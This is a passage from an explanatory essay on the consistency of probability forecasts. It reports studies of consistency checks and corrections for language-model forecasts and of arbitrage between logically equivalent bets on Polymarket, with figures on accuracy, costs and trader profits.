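Agreement between paraphrases was a weak guide to accuracy, especially on the news questions. Models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, which could explain much of the correlation. Models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so on questions from forecasting sites the knowledge test predicted accuracy about as well as agreement between paraphrases did.

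A forecaster can also easily pass the paraphrase check without any knowledge of the subject. If it always answers 50%, it gives equivalent questions the same probability, and it passes the negation check too. Checks involving conditional probabilities are harder to pass by accident, which may be why they were more informative.

### Correcting the forecasts

The common price that the trader chooses can also serve as a corrected forecast. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program wrote a paraphrase, asked the model about both versions, and averaged the log odds of the two answers.

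One round of averaging doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the original question, the program averages 50% with 60% and answers about 55%. When asked the first paraphrase, it averages 60% with 70% and answers about 65%, so the gap is still ten points.

Repeating the procedure helps because the averages then overlap more. After four rounds, the forecast combines the original question and four successive paraphrases, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The share of failed paraphrase checks on the news questions fell from 27% to 22% after one round and to 3% after four.

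The model's Brier score improved slightly, from 0.185 to 0.175, perhaps because averaging several answers removes some noise. But the model failed 95% of the checks that combine two events through a conditional probability, up from 88%. Correcting for negation cut negation failures from 43% to 9%, but the Brier score worsened to 0.201, and failures on a check of whether the probability of "A and B" is possible given those of A and B rose from 20% to 65%. Paleka and colleagues concluded that correcting one kind of inconsistency doesn't reliably improve accuracy or the other kinds of consistency.

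These results fit Konek's objection. Averaging makes equivalent questions agree, but nothing in the procedure favours whichever answer had better reasons behind it.

Correction also moves the cost of detecting incoherence onto the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues estimated that one round using all ten relations would take 49 model calls and cost about two cents per question. Each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49, so four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question. By comparison, the imaginary trader makes one cent from a pair that just fails the test.

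### Equivalent bets on Polymarket

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) studied a year of real trading on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy and sell shares in future events. Each question has a Yes share and a No share, and the correct one pays $1. Some markets contain several questions, exactly one of which should have the answer Yes, such as whether each party will win a particular state.

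Different markets can cover the same event in different ways. Traders might bet on who will win Georgia in one market and on the winning margin in another. "A Democrat wins Georgia" is then equivalent to a long "or" sentence that lists every possible Democratic margin. Suppose a Yes share in a Democratic win costs $0.50, and the shares in all the Democratic margins together cost $0.45. If shares in the other possible winners cost $0.50 in total, a trader can buy one share in each of those winners and each Democratic margin for $0.95, and exactly one of these shares will pay a dollar.

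To find such pairs, Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets that shared a topic and closing date. They reduced each market to its four most heavily traded outcomes and a fifth for everything else. Then they asked a 32-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 to list every combination of outcomes that could be true together. If two markets with *n* and *m* outcomes are unrelated, the list has *n* × *m* combinations. A shorter list means that some outcomes in one market rule out outcomes in the other.

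A shorter list is not enough for a sure profit. The winner of a swing state and the winner of the presidency are related, but neither determines the other. So a second program searched for a group of outcomes in each market such that one group contains its market's true outcome exactly when the other does. Joining the outcomes in each group with "or" then gives two logically equivalent sentences.

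Most of the work concerned 305 markets on the US election of November 2024.

| Stage | Pairs of markets |
|---|---|
| All possible pairs | 46,360 |
| The model reports a dependence | 1,576 |
| The program finds matching groups of outcomes | 374 |
| Saguillo and colleagues confirm the match by hand | 13 |

Many of the rejected pairs had only a weaker connection, and in others the model had treated different contests as the same, such as the popular vote and the electoral college. Among 2,267 pairs outside the main election group, the model found one dependent pair. It consisted of two markets on the number of named storms, whose ranges overlapped but did not match exactly.

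The search may have missed some equivalences. The model returned unusable answers for more than 4,700 election pairs. Saguillo and colleagues also tested it on single markets, whose possible results they already knew, and it listed those results correctly about 80% of the time.

Seven of the 13 confirmed pairs compare the winner in a state with the margin of victory there. Others connect the presidency with control of Congress or with the popular vote. At least one is not a logical equivalence, because it depends on New York's history of voting Democratic.

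Two contracts may pay out differently even if the sentences they are based on are equivalent. On Polymarket, holders of a digital token vote on disputed results, and the final result may differ from what happened. Saguillo and colleagues mention a chess championship in which two players were declared winners but the market could pay on only one. A trader who buys equivalent claims in separate markets is also betting that both markets will settle the same way.

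### The profit from equivalences

Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices. Only a tiny part of that came from equivalent claims in different markets.

| Relation between the shares | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Yes and No shares on one question | $10.6 million |
| Exclusive outcomes within one market | $29.0 million |
| Matching groups of outcomes in different markets | About $0.1 million |

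The listed profits for matching groups add up to about $95,000. More than $60,000 came from one pair, which connected the size of a Republican presidential victory with control of the presidency, the Senate and the House. The seven pairs about winners and margins within a state contributed none of the listed profit.

Here the trader pays for the whole search, including the pairs that turn out to be useless. The $95,000 profit comes to about $2 for each of the 46,360 comparisons, so a search like this one could be profitable if each comparison cost less than that and one trader captured all the profit. A model can make most of the comparisons cheaply, but a person then has to read hundreds of false matches. Gaps between markets also appeared mostly when few people were trading, and the average opportunity was worth at most about $100.

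The $95,000 measures incoherence in the market's prices, not necessarily in any losing trader's opinions. One trader may have sold a Democratic win too cheaply while another sold the Republican margins too cheaply. Each would have made a bet that seemed fair, and neither would have offered both of the prices that the arbitrageur combined, so no single trader need have faced a certain loss.

### When everybody knows the equivalence

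A Yes share and a No share on the same question must clearly be worth a dollar together. Selling a Yes share for $0.55 has the same effect as buying a No share for $0.45, so the price of No implies a second price for Yes. Polymarket's rules let anyone pay a dollar for one share of each kind, or hand in one of each and receive a dollar.

Even so, Saguillo and colleagues found gaps in 7,051 of about 17,200 questions. This count probably includes some gaps that nobody could have exploited. They calculated prices from completed trades, carried the last price forward for up to two and a half hours, and after that set it to zero. A share that had stopped trading could therefore look extremely cheap.

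The $10.6 million in profits is better evidence, because it comes from trades that people completed. One trader bought Yes and No shares for less than two cents each and made $58,983 on a single trade, a return of more than 2,400%. But Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases made within about an hour, so some of the profit may have come from price changes between purchases.

That delay also helps to explain why traders leave visible gaps open. Polymarket fills each order separately, so a trader may get the Yes share and then find that the cheap No share has gone. Suppose the two shares cost $0.98 together. If one attempt in ten leaves the trader with only one of them, and getting out of that position costs 20 cents on average, the expected result is

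0.9 × $0.02 − 0.1 × $0.20 = −$0.002.

The trader does better to leave the gap alone, although the equivalence is obvious.

Arbitrage between different markets also ties up a trader's money. A trader can exchange a matching Yes and No share for a dollar immediately, but usually has to hold shares in a state's winner and its margins until the election. Paying $0.97 for a certain dollar six months later earns about 3%.

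A bookie has to find an equivalence only once, but every pair carries the risk of an unfilled order and a wait for payment. Like a spread, that risk and delay discourage the bookie from exploiting a price gap.
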